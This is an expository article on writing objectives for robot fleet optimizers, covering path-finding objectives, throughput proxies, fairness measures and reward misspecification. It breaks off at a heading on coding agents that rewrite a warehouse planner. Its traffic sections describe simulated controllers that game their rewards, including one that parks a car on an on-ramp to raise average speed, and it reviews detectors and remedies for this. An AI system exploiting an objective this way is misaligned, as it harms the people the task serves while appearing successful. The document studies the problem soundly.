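# Specifying objectives for AI that coordinates fleets of robots

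## What a fleet optimizer does and how its objective is written

A fleet optimizer is software that decides which robot in a group does which task, by which route and when. Warehouse operators use fleet optimizers to move goods between shelves and workstations, and related software directs delivery drones and driverless taxis. People usually tell the software what counts as a good plan by giving it an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize. In warehouses, the objective is most often throughput, the number of tasks the fleet completes per unit of time.

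Besides throughput, operators want robots to keep clear of people, and they want customers with awkward orders to be served. Companies that share a space each expect a fair turn in it. These goals affect the plan only if the designers write them into the objective or into a constraint, which is a condition that every plan must meet even if breaking it would improve the plan's score on the objective.

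### Assignment and routing

A warehouse floor can be represented as a grid of squares. Shelves fill many of them, workstations sit along the edge, and robots drive on the rest. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a warehouse where each robot parks beside a shelf, picks up a package, takes it to a workstation and sets off for the next shelf. Real sites run up to 4,000 robots in one building.

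The optimizer repeatedly decides which robot takes which order (task assignment) and which squares each robot crosses, and when (routing). *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a warehouse of Meituan, a large Chinese shopping platform. Robot 31 reaches a pickup point, and a worker loads a dozen eggs onto it. The order database shows three customers waiting for a dozen eggs, at delivery ports 69, 142 and 83. The software assigns the robot to the order at port 83, then routes it there along a path that avoids the other 49 robots.

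Assignment and routing affect each other. The nearest port may be down a jammed aisle, and sending a robot there makes the jam worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their assignment rule around the route planner it would work with. In simulation, their system finished the same work in about 84% of the time Meituan's deployed system took, and could match that system's throughput with 60% of the robots.

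The simplest assignment rule, nearest-first, sends each free robot to the nearest waiting task. Another rule, joint pairing, considers all free robots and waiting tasks together and chooses the pairing with the smallest total travel distance. *Flow-Based Task Assignment for Large-Scale Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a simulated sorting center. With unlimited time to compute assignments, joint pairing completed 5.8% more tasks than nearest-first with 12,000 robots and 11.4% more with 20,000. With one second per step, which is closer to real operation, it completed 33% fewer tasks than nearest-first with 12,000 robots, because it kept reassigning robots and the route planner could not recompute their paths in time. A version that accounted for traffic and gave its draft routes to the planner nearly matched nearest-first with 12,000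 robots and completed 16% more tasks with 20,000.

### Lifelong multi-agent path finding

Researchers call the routing problem multi-agent path finding; the "agents" in the name are simply the robots. The standard definition comes from Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. It starts from a graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of locations and E is the set of links between neighboring locations. Each robot i has a start and a goal in V. Time runs in discrete steps, and at every step a robot either waits where it is or moves to a neighboring location. Write πᵢ(t) for the location of robot i at step t. Most planners then forbid two things for every pair of robots i and j:

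- sharing a location: πᵢ(t) = πⱼ(t);
- swapping locations: πᵢ(t+1) = πⱼ(t) and πⱼ(t+1) = πᵢ(t).

The second rule is there because two robots that trade places along one aisle would collide halfway, even though they never occupy the same square at the same step.

In the lifelong version of the problem, new tasks keep coming, as they do in a warehouse. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) writes gᵢ(t) for the goal of robot i at step t. The robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one, so a solution is an endless sequence of collision-free moves.

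The definition ignores a robot's size and momentum and assumes that turning takes no time, although Zhu and colleagues point out that real robots have to rotate before they change direction and that plans perform worse when rotation is slow. It also leaves out people. The two bans cover only conflicts between robots, so a plan can satisfy both and still send a robot through a spot where somebody is standing, unless the designers have added something to prevent it.

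### What the standard objectives measure

Any busy floor has many possible collision-free plans, and the objective ranks them. For a single batch of trips, Stern and colleagues list two common objectives. Makespan is the arrival time of the last robot, maxᵢ |πᵢ|, where |πᵢ| is the number of steps robot i needs. Sum of costs, or total travel time, is Σᵢ |πᵢ|. These are still the standard pair in *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026).

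Minimizing total travel time and minimizing makespan, the time until the last robot arrives, can produce different plans even for two robots, so the choice of objective can determine which robot gives way. *Which Objective Function is Solved Faster in Multi-Agent Pathfinding?* (Švancara, Atzmon and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a small map where the robots' routes overlap. Minimizing total travel time sends the first robot on a 6-step detour while the second drives straight to its goal in 3 steps, for a total of 9. Minimizing makespan lets the first robot take the short route in 5 steps and makes the second wait 2 steps before its 3-step trip. Both robots then arrive by step 5, but the total rises to 10.

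Makespan measures only when the last robot arrives, so the other robots can arrive later, up to that time, without changing it. Total travel time ignores how delay is distributed, so one robot stuck for 100 steps counts the same as 100 robots held up for one step each. Neither fits a warehouse with an endless stream of orders, where there is no last arrival, so lifelong planners use throughput. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines throughput as the number of times robots reach their goals within a period T. Throughput doesn't account for which tasks were completed or how long each had been waiting.

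An example shows how much that omission can matter. A robot has 60 minutes, and the waiting orders are 60 near ones that take 1 minute each and 6 far ones that take 5 minutes each. If the robot serves only near orders, it completes 60. If it serves all the far orders first, they take 30 minutes and leave time for 30 near orders, for a total of 36. If the operator requires at least two far orders, the robot spends 10 minutes on them and completes 50 near orders, for a total of 52. Each far order replaces five near ones and so lowers the total by four, which is why an optimizer that maximizes throughput alone serves no far orders.

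The robot might still get to the far orders in the next hour, depending on how fast new near orders arrive. If they arrive at one a minute or more, the same arithmetic repeats every hour and the far orders wait indefinitely, which is called starvation. If they arrive more slowly, the robot has spare minutes and can increase throughput by using them to fill far orders. This kind of starvation happens in busy periods, so a test on a quiet afternoon would miss it.

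The same gap appears in proofs about nearest-task-first rules. *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (2026) proves that one such rule eventually finishes every task. The proof assumes that new tasks eventually stop arriving, so the guarantee does not cover a warehouse that keeps taking orders.

### Three ways to add a second concern

If the operator decides that far orders matter, the designers can write this into the optimizer as a weighted term, a constraint or a strict order of priority.

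With a weighted term, the optimizer maximizes a sum such as throughput − w × harm, where the weight w sets how much throughput one unit of harm is worth. In the example, if each far order counts as w near ones, a plan with f far orders scores (60 − 5f) + wf, or 60 + (w − 5)f. The best plan serves no far orders when w is below 5 and all six when w is above 5. At 5, every plan ties. No weight makes the plan with two far orders the only best one, though an operator might well find it the most sensible. A curved penalty can do this. If half the square of the number of far orders left undone is subtracted from each plan's total orders, the plan with two far orders scores highest (52 − 8 = 44). But few people would guess that formula from the wish "serve a couple of far orders an hour".

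Experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, run into a similar problem. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while meeting extra requirements, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both and still performed well at the main task. With three requirements, none of the 343 did. Weights that were too low had no effect, and weights that were too high kept the character from reaching its goal. Some of these failures may come from the training, which does not reliably find the best behavior for a given reward. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*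 (2026), the smallest non-zero penalty tried, 0.01, already pushed lava visits close to their minimum, a jump much like the one in the warehouse arithmetic. Combining the terms at a later stage of the training calculation gave smoother control, so the jump was partly due to the training method.

Weights also depend on scale. Zheng and colleagues use a reward that combines the distance robots still have to travel with penalties for stalled robots and failed plans. They set both penalty weights to 1,000 by experiment and note that the weights should increase with the size of the map. Luo and colleagues, whose objective for arranging shelves adds a congestion term to a trip-length term, instead compute the weight so that the two terms are equal on the original layout. This method transfers better between warehouses, but making the terms equal at the start is a convention that doesn't establish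 how much congestion a shorter trip justifies.

With a constraint, the optimizer instead maximizes throughput among the plans that satisfy a condition, here f ≥ 2, and so reaches the 52-order plan directly. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) frames an industrial warehouse problem as completing as many orders per hour as possible, subject to collision avoidance, legal order assignments and decisions fast enough for real time. In reinforcement learning, the method of Roy and colleagues gives each constraint a weight that rises while the controller breaks the constraint and falls once it complies. The designer specifies an acceptable rate of lava visits, and the software searches for the weight.

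Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That seems right, but an operator can discuss "at least two far orders an hour" with a customer, which isn't true of w = 5. This threshold also gives no credit for a third far order, and a badly chosen threshold may be impossible to meet. For example, requiring all 66 orders within the hour would fail because they take 90 minutes.

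The remaining option is a strict, or lexicographic, order of priority. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025) give the example of a warehouse where human safety comes before delivery time and delivery time before energy. Each plan has a list of costs in that order. The optimizer compares two plans at the first cost where they differ and chooses the one with the lower cost there, regardless of the later costs. This method needs no weights. Their planner handled up to ten objectives and, in other runs, up to 35 robots.

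In a strict order, however, a lower priority only breaks ties. With throughput on top, the example gives 60 near orders and no far ones; with far orders on top, it gives 36. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that each level severely narrows the choices left to the next, so a strict order copes poorly with many conflicting aims. It also cannot treat two aims as equally important, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes for driverless cars. And a top priority taken literally can override every other aim. If it is to minimize the time robots spend near people, and nothing requires the robots to deliver, the best solution is to keep the whole fleet parked.

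### When the objective is only a stand-in

Throughput is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants, which might be satisfied customers at a reasonable cost with nobody hurt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimize than the real aim.

Reward misspecification is a gap between the objective as written and what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. If the operator would rather complete 52 orders, including two far ones, than 60 near ones, then throughput is misspecified even before any software has run.

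Reward hacking is behavior that scores well on the written objective by exploiting the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. For example, a simulated car on a ramp stopped merging because that raised the average speed on the highway. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that in such cases the optimizer is often optimizing the objective exactly as specified. The paper also distinguishes flawed scoring rules from flawed environments, such as a simulator with a bug that lets a controller skip the hard part of its task, though it adds that the boundary is fuzzy. A flawed scoring rule requires a new objective, while a flawed simulator has to be repaired.

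Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking more strictly, by comparing the optimized system with an ordinary way of operating. They call a proxy reasonable if it rises and falls with the true objective under that ordinary way of operating. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true objective worse off than it was before. Suppose a human dispatcher used to complete 52 orders an hour, including two far orders, and left four far orders undone. The near-only plan completes 60 and leaves six far orders undone. If the operator would give up m completed orders to avoid leaving one far order undone, the dispatcher's hour is worth 52 − 4m and the near-only hour 60 − 6m. The near-only plan is therefore worse, and counts as hacking, only if m is greater than 4. An operator with a lower m would call the same plan an improvement, so the label depends on m, which the throughput figure does not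 include.

Some bad outcomes come from emergent fleet behavior rather than a flawed objective. Emergent behavior is a pattern that appears only when many robots act together and that no single robot was programmed to produce. In one layout that Luo and colleagues simulated, 150 robots completed about 5 tasks per step. With 200 robots, congestion caused more congestion in eight of ten runs, until the robots could no longer move and throughput fell to zero. On a smaller scale, a ring of robots can deadlock, with each one waiting for the square that the next one occupies, so that none can move. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen under their repair rule, which makes robots wait whenever their planned moves conflict. A ban on collisions does not prevent deadlock, because the robots can stall without colliding. Deadlock can be dangerous outside a warehouse, where whole robotaxi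 fleets have stopped at once.

### Measuring fairness

The far orders raise a question of fairness as well as efficiency, and answering it requires measuring how well each party does. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) defines the welfare of robot i as Wᵢ = uᵢ − cᵢ|πᵢ|, the value of reaching its goal minus the cost of the steps it takes. Maximizing total welfare, Σᵢ Wᵢ, can leave large differences between robots. Two measures show those differences.

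A planner can use two measures of fairness, both based on Wᵢ, the outcome for party i. The first is the outcome of the worst-off party, minᵢ Wᵢ, which a planner that follows max-min fairness maximizes. The second is the largest difference in outcome between any two parties, |Wᵢ − Wⱼ|, which the planner keeps below a tolerance ε.

In the near-and-far example, the parties are two groups of customers, and the share of each group's orders that is served can be a proxy for its welfare.

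| Plan | Near orders served | Far orders served | Total | Worst-off group's share | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near orders only | 60 of 60 | 0 of 6 | 60 | 0% | 100 points |
| Two far orders | 50 of 60 | 2 of 6 | 52 | 33% | 50 points |
| Four far orders | 40 of 60 | 4 of 6 | 44 | 67% | 0 points |
| All far orders first | 30 of 60 | 6 of 6 | 36 | 50% | 50 points |

Serving four far orders is best on both measures, though it completes 16 fewer orders than the throughput maximum. Two far orders and six far orders have the same spread, but the worst-off group gets a third of its orders with two and half with six. A robot that stayed parked all hour would have a spread of zero, since both groups would get nothing, which is a good reason not to use the spread alone. The worst-off share doesn't account for how much everyone else gives up for a small gain to the worst-off group.

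Anand and colleagues treat fairness mostly as a constraint. Their planner collects the collision-free plans whose spread stays within ε, applies further fairness tests, and picks the remaining plan with the highest total welfare. The search is exhaustive, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of robots, so it is far from able to handle a warehouse with thousands of them. Their formula also treats each robot as a party with its own interests, which makes sense for drones that belong to competing companies. In a warehouse with a single owner, a longer route doesn't make a robot worse off, and the outcomes that need measuring are those of the customers and the people who work on the floor.

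## Simulated cars that block others to raise an average

The example of the car that stopped merging comes from experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately gave traffic controllers flawed rewards. In the best-known one, they rewarded a controller for the average speed of all the cars on the road, although the real aim was short commutes. After training, the controller parked the car it was driving on an on-ramp. This raised the average speed, because highway traffic never had to slow down to let the car in, but it left the people in the car stuck on the ramp.

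The result dates from 2022 and involved controllers that were small neural networks. It is still the best-documented case of a fleet controller exploiting its objective, and researchers were using the same ramp to test remedies as recently as April 2026.

### The simulator and the controller

The experiments ran in Flow, a traffic simulator that extends an older one called SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The trained controller drives the rest by setting each car's acceleration. Its input for each car includes the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, but not how long any passenger has been traveling.

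Pan and colleagues used two road layouts. In the merge layout, cars from an on-ramp join a straight highway. In the bottleneck layout, 1 to 4 controlled cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones drive along a road that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

The team trained each controller on a proxy reward, then scored it on a "true" reward that represented the real aim and was not used in training. In the traffic tasks, the true reward favored short commutes and gentle acceleration. A controller that does well on it merges onto the highway and slows the other cars a little. When Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced the case, the stopped car also blocked the cars behind it on the ramp, and their commutes kept getting longer until the simulation ended.

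### Why an average can favor a parked car

Suppose, for example, that 20 cars drive along the highway at 25 meters per second (m/s) while one car stands on the ramp. The average speed is (20 × 25 + 0)/21, or 23.8 m/s. If the car merges, and all 21 settle at 22 m/s, the average falls by 1.8 m/s. The speed reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though it never arrives.

More generally, suppose n cars are driving on the highway at speed v, and merging would slow everyone to speed u. Parking the ramp car gives a higher average speed whenever u < nv/(n + 1), or equivalently, whenever merging would slow traffic by more than 1/(n + 1). This threshold falls as the highway gets busier, from 4.8% with 20 highway cars to about 1% with 100.

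A queue on the ramp can make merging the better choice again. If two more cars are stuck behind the parked one, the average falls to 500/23, or 21.7 m/s, which is below the 22 m/s for merging (assuming that all 23 cars could still drive at that speed). So this reward favors letting people off the ramp only if enough of them would otherwise be stuck.

Commute time reverses the ranking, but only after the parked car has waited long enough. Suppose the road is 1 kilometer long. If the car merges, everyone's commute is 45.5 seconds. If it parks, the 20 highway cars take 40 seconds each, and the average is (800 + T)/21, where T is the time in seconds the parked car has spent so far. This average exceeds 45.5 seconds only once T passes about 155 seconds, so in a two-minute test, parking would look better on both measures.

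### Four flawed rewards for the same traffic

Average speed was one of four proxies that Pan and colleagues tried in the traffic simulator. They sort such proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. An "ontological" misspecification uses the wrong concept. For example, congestion can mean long commutes or low speeds, and the designer picks the one that doesn't match the aim. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period. In their example, a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

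| Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |

The types are useful mainly because they call for different repairs. A designer can fix a misweighted reward by changing the weight, if somebody knows what it should be. Changing the weight on average speed won't make it measure commute time, so that proxy needs a different measurement. A scope error may need more sensors. The throughput objective in the near-and-far example is closest to a wrong concept, since it uses the number of completed orders as a proxy for satisfied customers.

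One flawed proxy in the table gave acceleration too little weight, but the controllers trained with it did not lose true reward. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across traffic and three other simulated tasks (pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game). The true reward fell for five of the nine.

### Larger networks and finer control

The team then kept each flawed reward fixed and made the controllers more capable by increasing the width and depth of their networks. The largest networks had roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward tended to fall.

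With average speed as the reward, the fall was abrupt. Smaller networks merged, while larger ones parked the car. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. It likely happens because strategies between merging and parking score poorly, since a car that hesitates on the ramp loses speed itself and still disturbs the highway when it joins. "Larger" is relative here, because the controller that the team later used as a model of acceptable behavior for this reward had a single hidden layer of four units.

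Finer control had a similar effect. In another traffic experiment, the team rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size ε, then made ε smaller while keeping the network the same size. The proxy reward stayed about constant while the true reward fell. I think this result is more worrying for an operator, because someone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

More capability was not always harmful. In the video game, where one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and earned more true reward. But the ramp result means that the results of a safety test on a modest controller may not hold for a more capable one trained on the same objective. This matters for fleets because operators upgrade their software, and some now have coding agents rewrite it to raise a throughput score.

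### Could anyone have noticed?

Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward does not always reveal the risk of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each controller, using controllers from the first 1% of training and those with the highest proxy reward. For most proxies, the correlation was strongly positive, yet reward hacking still occurred. The exception was average speed on the merge layout, where the correlation was negative.

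Laidlaw and colleagues found the opposite correlation between nearly the same two measures. When a controller that imitates human driving handled the cars, higher average speed clearly correlated with shorter commutes. Both findings can be true because the correlation depends on how the cars are driven. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from human driving contain almost no examples of the behavior that raises average speed while lengthening commutes. An operator who checked the proxy against records of ordinary traffic would probably have approved it.

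Another option is to inspect the trained controller. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test detectors that do this. A detector is given a trusted controller, which people have judged acceptable, and must flag misbehaving ones without access to the true reward. At every tenth step of a traffic run, it takes the probability distributions over accelerations that the trusted controller and the tested one produce in the same situation, and measures the distance between them. It then summarizes the distances over the run as a mean or a range.

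The standard score for such a detector (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing scores 50%. The two detectors based on the mean scored 89% on the bottleneck layout. On the paper's best-known case, the ramp with average speed as the reward, they scored 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing. A detector based on the range scored 71% on that case, but only 57% when the flaw was one of scope, where the other two scored 75%.

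An operator who doesn't know which flaw the reward has would not know which detector to trust. The samples were also small. The average-speed test had 23 controllers, 7 of them bad. One member of the team did the labeling.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a remedy that follows from their definition of reward hacking. If a proxy is reliable only in the situations that ordinary driving produces, the controller should pay a price for leaving them. Their method starts with a base controller, here one trained to imitate the simulated human drivers. It then maximizes

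J(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

J(π) is the proxy reward of the new controller π. Its occupancy measure, μ_π, is roughly the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with earlier moments counting for more. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far μ_π differs from the base controller's occupancy measure, μ_base. Under ordinary driving, the proxy has standard deviation σ and correlation r with the true reward. A perfect proxy has r = 1 and needs no penalty.

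The penalty rises steeply for rare behavior. Suppose for simplicity that a car is either moving or standing on the ramp, and that in ordinary traffic it stands 1% of the time. If a controller makes the car stand 2% of the time, √χ² is about 0.1, but it rises to about 4.9 if the car stands half the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)). If that amount is positive, the new controller is better than the base. The proof requires that the new controller enter only situations that the base controller also enters, and using the bound requires an estimate of r.

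Nobody can list every traffic situation, so the method trains a second network to tell the two controllers' behavior apart and estimates the occupancy ratio from that network's output. The ramp results are medians over five training runs, each with a different seed (the number that fixes the random events). Scores closer to zero are better.

| Controller | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
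| Base controller, imitating human drivers | −2.28 |
| Average speed, with a χ² penalty on unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Average speed, with a χ² penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed alone produced results about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the full penalty, training on the same flawed reward achieved about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. The simpler penalty, which looks only at actions, did nearly as well. The gap between the two penalties was much larger in insulin dosing, because small changes in each dose add up to very different glucose levels.

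These figures come from the best penalty weight, and the method is sensitive to that choice. At a weight of 0.00001, the true reward was −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty. At 0.00004, it was −1.15 thousand. At 0.00002, the median was nearly as good (−1.35 thousand), but the standard deviation across runs was about 30 thousand, which suggests that some runs still ended with a parked car. Laidlaw and colleagues could pick the best weight because they had the true reward for evaluation. An operator who had the true reward could train on it directly and would not need the penalty.

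### Training against the worst plausible reward

That objection is one starting point for Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They treat the true reward as unknown. It could be any reward whose correlation with the proxy, under ordinary driving, equals r. Their controller maximizes its score under whichever of these candidates is worst for it. This sounds like an endless search, but they solve the inner problem with algebra, and what remains is to maximize

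r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²).

P is the average proxy reward, rescaled so that ordinary driving has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and χ² is the departure from ordinary driving, as before. Subtracting P² removes the part of the departure that the proxy accounts for, where the unknown reward must track the proxy as closely as r requires. The smaller r is, the less weight the proxy gets and the more heavily the rest of the departure is penalized.

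A second version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For the ramp, these features are speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between cars). This rules out some absurd rewards and lets a designer see which weights the controller would perform worst under.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also retrained that method with a more thoroughly trained occupancy estimator. The proxy again used speed in place of the true reward's commute time. This table uses a different scale from the previous one, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

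| Controller | True reward | Worst-case reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, imitating human drivers | −1,004 | 0 |
| Penalty method | −666 | −19,600 |
| Penalty method, better estimator | −799 | −13,500 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 |
| Worst-case training, known features | −675 | −11,900 |

The penalty method did best on the true reward that the experimenters had in mind. Worst-case training achieved about three quarters of the penalty method's improvement over the reference, and the version with known features achieved about 97%. But the general version was far less vulnerable if the true reward turned out to be something else. That looks like a sensible trade for an operator who is unsure what the proxy leaves out.

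In the worst-case column, the reference controller scores zero by construction, so even −268 is far below ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues prove that their objective is a lower bound on the true improvement, but a negative lower bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. The evidence that their controller beats human-style driving on the ramp comes from the measured result, which again required the true reward.

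Choosing r is also harder than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and selected 0.3 by its worst-case score, which an operator could do without knowing the true reward. On the ramp, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 produced controllers that beat the reference. The other seven values did worse, with true rewards between −1,034 and −1,428, so they would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The penalty method beat the reference at seven of the nine corresponding settings, although those covered only a narrow range of penalty weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r, and suggest estimating it from a sample of situations with measured true rewards.

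The feature weights are a more modest benefit, and they are not easy to interpret. In the final evaluation on the proxy's own features, headway had the largest weight in the worst-case reward for three of the four trained controllers, which suggests that following distance is their weak spot. For the fourth, trained with the original penalty method, speed had slightly more weight than headway. During training of the known-features version, acceleration had the largest weight and headway stayed near zero. I would treat the weights as a hint about what to measure next.

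Both methods leave the proxy as it is and restrain the controller. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy, using judgments about which of two recorded runs is better. Its tests include the same ramp with the same average-speed reward. This approach suits fleet operators because a dispatcher who could never write down the right formula could easily reject a run with a car parked on the ramp. Someone has to see such a run first, so it is important to search for failures in simulation.

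In all these experiments, the experimenters decided what the "true" reward was. In their insulin-dosing tests, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true aim and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the opposite. Hardly anyone would defend the car parked on the ramp, but the right answer at a bottleneck is less obvious.

### Keeping one fast lane at a bottleneck

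In *Fairness and Robustness of Mixed Autonomous Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Athalye, Hwang and Nayak simulated a road in Flow that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. Software controlled about 10% of the cars. The controller received average positions and speeds for each part of the road and the recent outflow, meaning the number of cars leaving the bottleneck. It raised or lowered the maximum speed of the controlled cars in each lane and segment. Its reward was the outflow over the last five seconds.

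The controller learned to use its cars to hold up traffic in some lanes and keep another clear, so that a single fast stream passed through the narrow part. This probably works because merging makes drivers brake, and fewer cars try to merge from a blocked lane.

Unlike the parked car on the ramp, this behavior achieved what the designers had asked for, which was to get more cars through per hour. But it left whoever was in a blocked lane worse off, much as maximizing warehouse throughput did to customers with far orders.

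To make the lanes more equal, Athalye and colleagues added a penalty for differences in speed. For a stretch of road with k lanes, they computed the standard deviation of the lanes' average speeds:

σ = √(Σᵢ(vᵢ − μ)²/k),

where vᵢ is the average speed in lane i and μ is the mean of those averages. The full reward was then

R = F − 0.1σ₄ − 0.1σ₂,

where F is the outflow reward, σ₄ is the spread in the stretch where four lanes merge into two, and σ₂ is the spread where two merge into one. They also tried a version that penalized only σ₂. They chose the weight of 0.1 to bring the penalty to about the same size as the outflow reward, much as Luo and colleagues did with congestion in their warehouse layouts.

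They ran the experiment in two settings. In the first, human drivers could not change lanes. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| No lane changes | No controlled cars | Outflow reward only | Penalty on σ₂ | Penalty on σ₄ and σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed spread, four-lane stretch (σ₄) | 2.94 | 6.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Speed spread, two-lane stretch (σ₂) | 0.07 | 5.18 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
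| Outflow, vehicles per hour | 1,402 ± 22 | 1,590 ± 69 | 1,490 ± 9 | 1,515 ± 31 |
| Outflow as a share of inflow | 56% | 63% | 59% | 60% |

In the second setting, human drivers changed lanes as they do in the simulator's standard model.

| Lane changes allowed | No controlled cars | Outflow reward only | Penalty on σ₂ | Penalty on σ₄ and σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed spread, four-lane stretch (σ₄) | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
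| Speed spread, two-lane stretch (σ₂) | 0.36 | 7.93 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Outflow, vehicles per hour | 1,427 ± 21 | 1,733 ± 71 | 1,496 ± 26 | 1,500 ± 30 |
| Outflow as a share of inflow | 57% | 69% | 60% | 60% |

With the penalty, the lanes moved at nearly the same speed, as intended. Athalye and colleagues describe the loss of throughput as slight, and it is fairly small as a share of total outflow, at 5% in the first setting and 13% in the second. But the controlled cars were meant to improve on traffic without them, and the penalty removed much of that improvement. With lane changes allowed, the controlled cars added 306 vehicles per hour when only outflow counted and 72 when the full penalty applied, a loss of about three quarters of the gain. Without lane changes, the gain fell from 188 to 113 vehicles per hour, or about 40%.

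The penalized controllers still had higher outflow than all-human traffic, and in most cases their lanes were more equal too. A city might happily accept the outflow lost to the penalty, but a fleet operator paid per completed trip might not.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come from a student project for an MIT course in spring 2021, and the students called the results preliminary. They trained each controller for only 50 rounds and with only one random seed, so the ± figures don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The text also gives an inflow of 1,900 vehicles per hour, but the outflow shares in the tables imply about 2,500.

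Another experiment suggests the remaining gain may be fragile. When the team added five randomly drawn types of human driver, the controller with the full penalty let through 1,416 vehicles per hour in the setting without lane changes. That is 14 more than the all-human baseline, which used only the standard driver.

The penalty also covers only the stretches just before the two merges. A controller could make those lanes equal by holding cars back further upstream, where their delay doesn't count. The fairness term would then have a scope error too. Athalye and colleagues suggest penalizing speed differences among all lanes as a next step.

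## Coding agents told to raise throughput in one warehouse

Training could change only the numbers inside the traffic controllers' neural networks, but a coding agent can rewrite a whole planner. Coding agents are language models that write, run and revise software by themselves. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a general warehouse planner and told them to raise its throughput on one simulated floor. Half of the team works at Symbotic, which makes warehouse robot systems, and the floor is modeled on an existing automated warehouse.

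They reason that operators run the same general planner at many sites because experts don't have time to tune it for each one. But each site keeps the same layout and largely the same processes every day, so a planner could give up flexibility that the site never uses in exchange for more throughput.

### The floor and the starting planner

The floor is a grid of 35 by 39 squares, and robots can drive on 691 of them. The 19 storage aisles and 8 station lanes are one robot wide, and a wall splits the floor into halves that connect through a single square. There are 100 robots, each able to carry two cases, and a run lasts 400 time steps. New tasks replace finished ones, so 200 are always open. About half the tasks are outbound (from storage to a station) and half are inbound. A robot must stand still for four steps to pick up or deliver a case, and nothing can pass it in an aisle while it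 does.

The agents started from a version of *ITA-LaCAM* (2026), a planner that assigns tasks and plans routes in the same search. This version has about 9,000 lines of code. It completed 1.23 tasks per step, or about 490 per run. It had one second for each planning call but used about 5 milliseconds, because a faulty comparison made it stop at its first solution.

The team ran six campaigns, each with one agent and 100 official evaluations. The agents worked inside a framework from *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), built for long searches of this kind. The framework hides the scoring program's details from the agent and periodically prompts the agent to take notes or try a new direction. In four campaigns, the agent had to base every idea on one of 137 summaries of papers and competition reports. In the other two, it could use any source it named.

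### The task contract as a specification

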